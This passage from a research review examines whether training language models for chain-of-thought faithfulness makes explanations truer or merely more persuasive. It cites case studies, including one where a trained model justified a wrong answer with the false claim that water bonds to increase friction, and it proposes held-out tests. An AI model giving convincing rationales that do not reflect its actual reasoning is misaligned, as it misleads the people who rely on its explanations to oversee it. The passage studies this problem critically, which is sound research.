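*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) also found that preference training worked better than imitation. The preference pairs were based on how closely the words that mattered to an answer matched those that mattered to its explanation. Training improved this match without reducing accuracy, though the match was again both the training target and the test.

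### What the shared gains looked like

To see what had changed, FaithMATE examined the Qwen chains whose scores rose most on each corruption test. These chains came from 27 questions, 15 of which were among the top gains on at least two tests. It found that the shared gains came largely from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

One question asks what decaying vegetation makes possible. In its original chain, the model wrote that petrol had no specific connection with decaying vegetation, but still chose gas-powered motors. After training, it wrote that petrol comes from fossil fuels, which form from decaying vegetation. The Early Answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99.

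A reader would find the new chain much more convincing. It may also be more faithful, because the original argued against the answer and so could hardly have been the reason for it. But the corruption scores measure how much more confident the model is in its answer with its own chain than with a damaged version. Choosing the highest-scoring chains therefore favours arguments that raise the model's confidence, and those will often persuade people too.

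Persuasive arguments can also be wrong. On a question about which wheel would stop a car quickest, the model's original explanation favored dry brake pads, but its answer was wet ones. After training, the answer was still wet pads, and the explanation now supported it by stating that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. The Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Four of the 15 shared cases ended in a wrong answer.

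Gains on a single test were sometimes even less informative. In one case, the original chain stated the decisive fact before going through the options, and the new chain stated it afterwards. The Early Answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. The researchers describe this as less rationalisation after the fact, but the test cuts the chain short, so moving the decisive fact later can raise the score even if the model settles on its answer as early as before. Eight other cases improved only on Adding Mistakes, mainly because the chains dropped redundant material.

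The unlearning metric picked out mostly different questions, and some of their chains hardly changed. One chain's score rose by 0.77 although the new text was only slightly clearer. Greater plausibility seems an unlikely cause of that rise. But unlearning irrelevant knowledge can also produce substantial scores, so the model may have become easier to disrupt.

Accuracy rose in all 30 runs on OpenBookQA, by about 7 points on average, while average accuracy on LogiQA hardly changed. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the chains, on the grounds that people can't judge faithfulness. But people can judge plausibility, and their ratings would have shown how closely the gains in plausibility matched the gains in faithfulness.

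### What can a change in plausibility or accuracy show?

When faithfulness and plausibility scores both rise after training, the explanations may have become more accurate or merely more convincing, or the model may now have more sensible reasons. If the faithfulness score rises while plausibility falls, the rise is better evidence of accuracy. On a metric that rewards plausibility, the fall should have lowered the score, so something else must have raised it. This reasoning doesn't apply to hint tests, which tend to favour explanations that people find less convincing.

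A fall in plausibility also doesn't show that greater faithfulness caused it, since training may have made the explanations shorter or more formulaic. Researchers could check this by training another copy of the model on the same explanations, each paired with the wrong input. Any loss of plausibility or accuracy that also appears in this copy is a side effect of the extra training.

A change in accuracy means the model makes different decisions after training, so the explanations before and after don't describe the same thing. The model may have more sensible reasons for its decisions if accuracy rises, or its decisions may have become easier to change by altering the input if accuracy falls. In either case, we can't tell from the change in accuracy what is lost by explaining a fixed set of decisions faithfully.

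Jia and colleagues separate training from testing more than most studies do. They reward only success at the task, but change how the model learns from that reward. In one version, they stop the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while they calculate each update, so it has to rely on the chain of thought. They then test the model by inserting wrong hints into mathematics problems, though training on those problems involved no hints. They report that the chains of thought disclosed shortcuts more often, and that in some settings the models were less easily misled. Some of their other measures are less independent of the training, because they track how directly the answer depends on the prompt, which the training suppresses.

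Several held-out tests would make the results of faithfulness training easier to interpret:

- **Fixed decisions.** Researchers could record how the original model answers a set of inputs and their edited versions, then score the old and new explanations against that record. Changes in the model's decisions could not affect the result.
- **Another model's labels.** They could train a copy of the model to mention the words that influenced a different model. If its score rises almost as much, the training mostly teaches which words tend to matter to any model.
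- **Planted reasons.** After training on ordinary tasks, they could teach the model to follow a meaningless token and check whether its explanations cite it. A plausible explanation would leave the token out, so a model couldn't pass by writing what people expect. The training would have to exclude explanations of this kind, or the model might pass by repeating a learned formula.
- **Blind ratings.** People could rate how convincing the old and new explanations are without being told which is which. If the faithfulness gain disappears among pairs with equal ratings, plausibility probably accounts for much of it.
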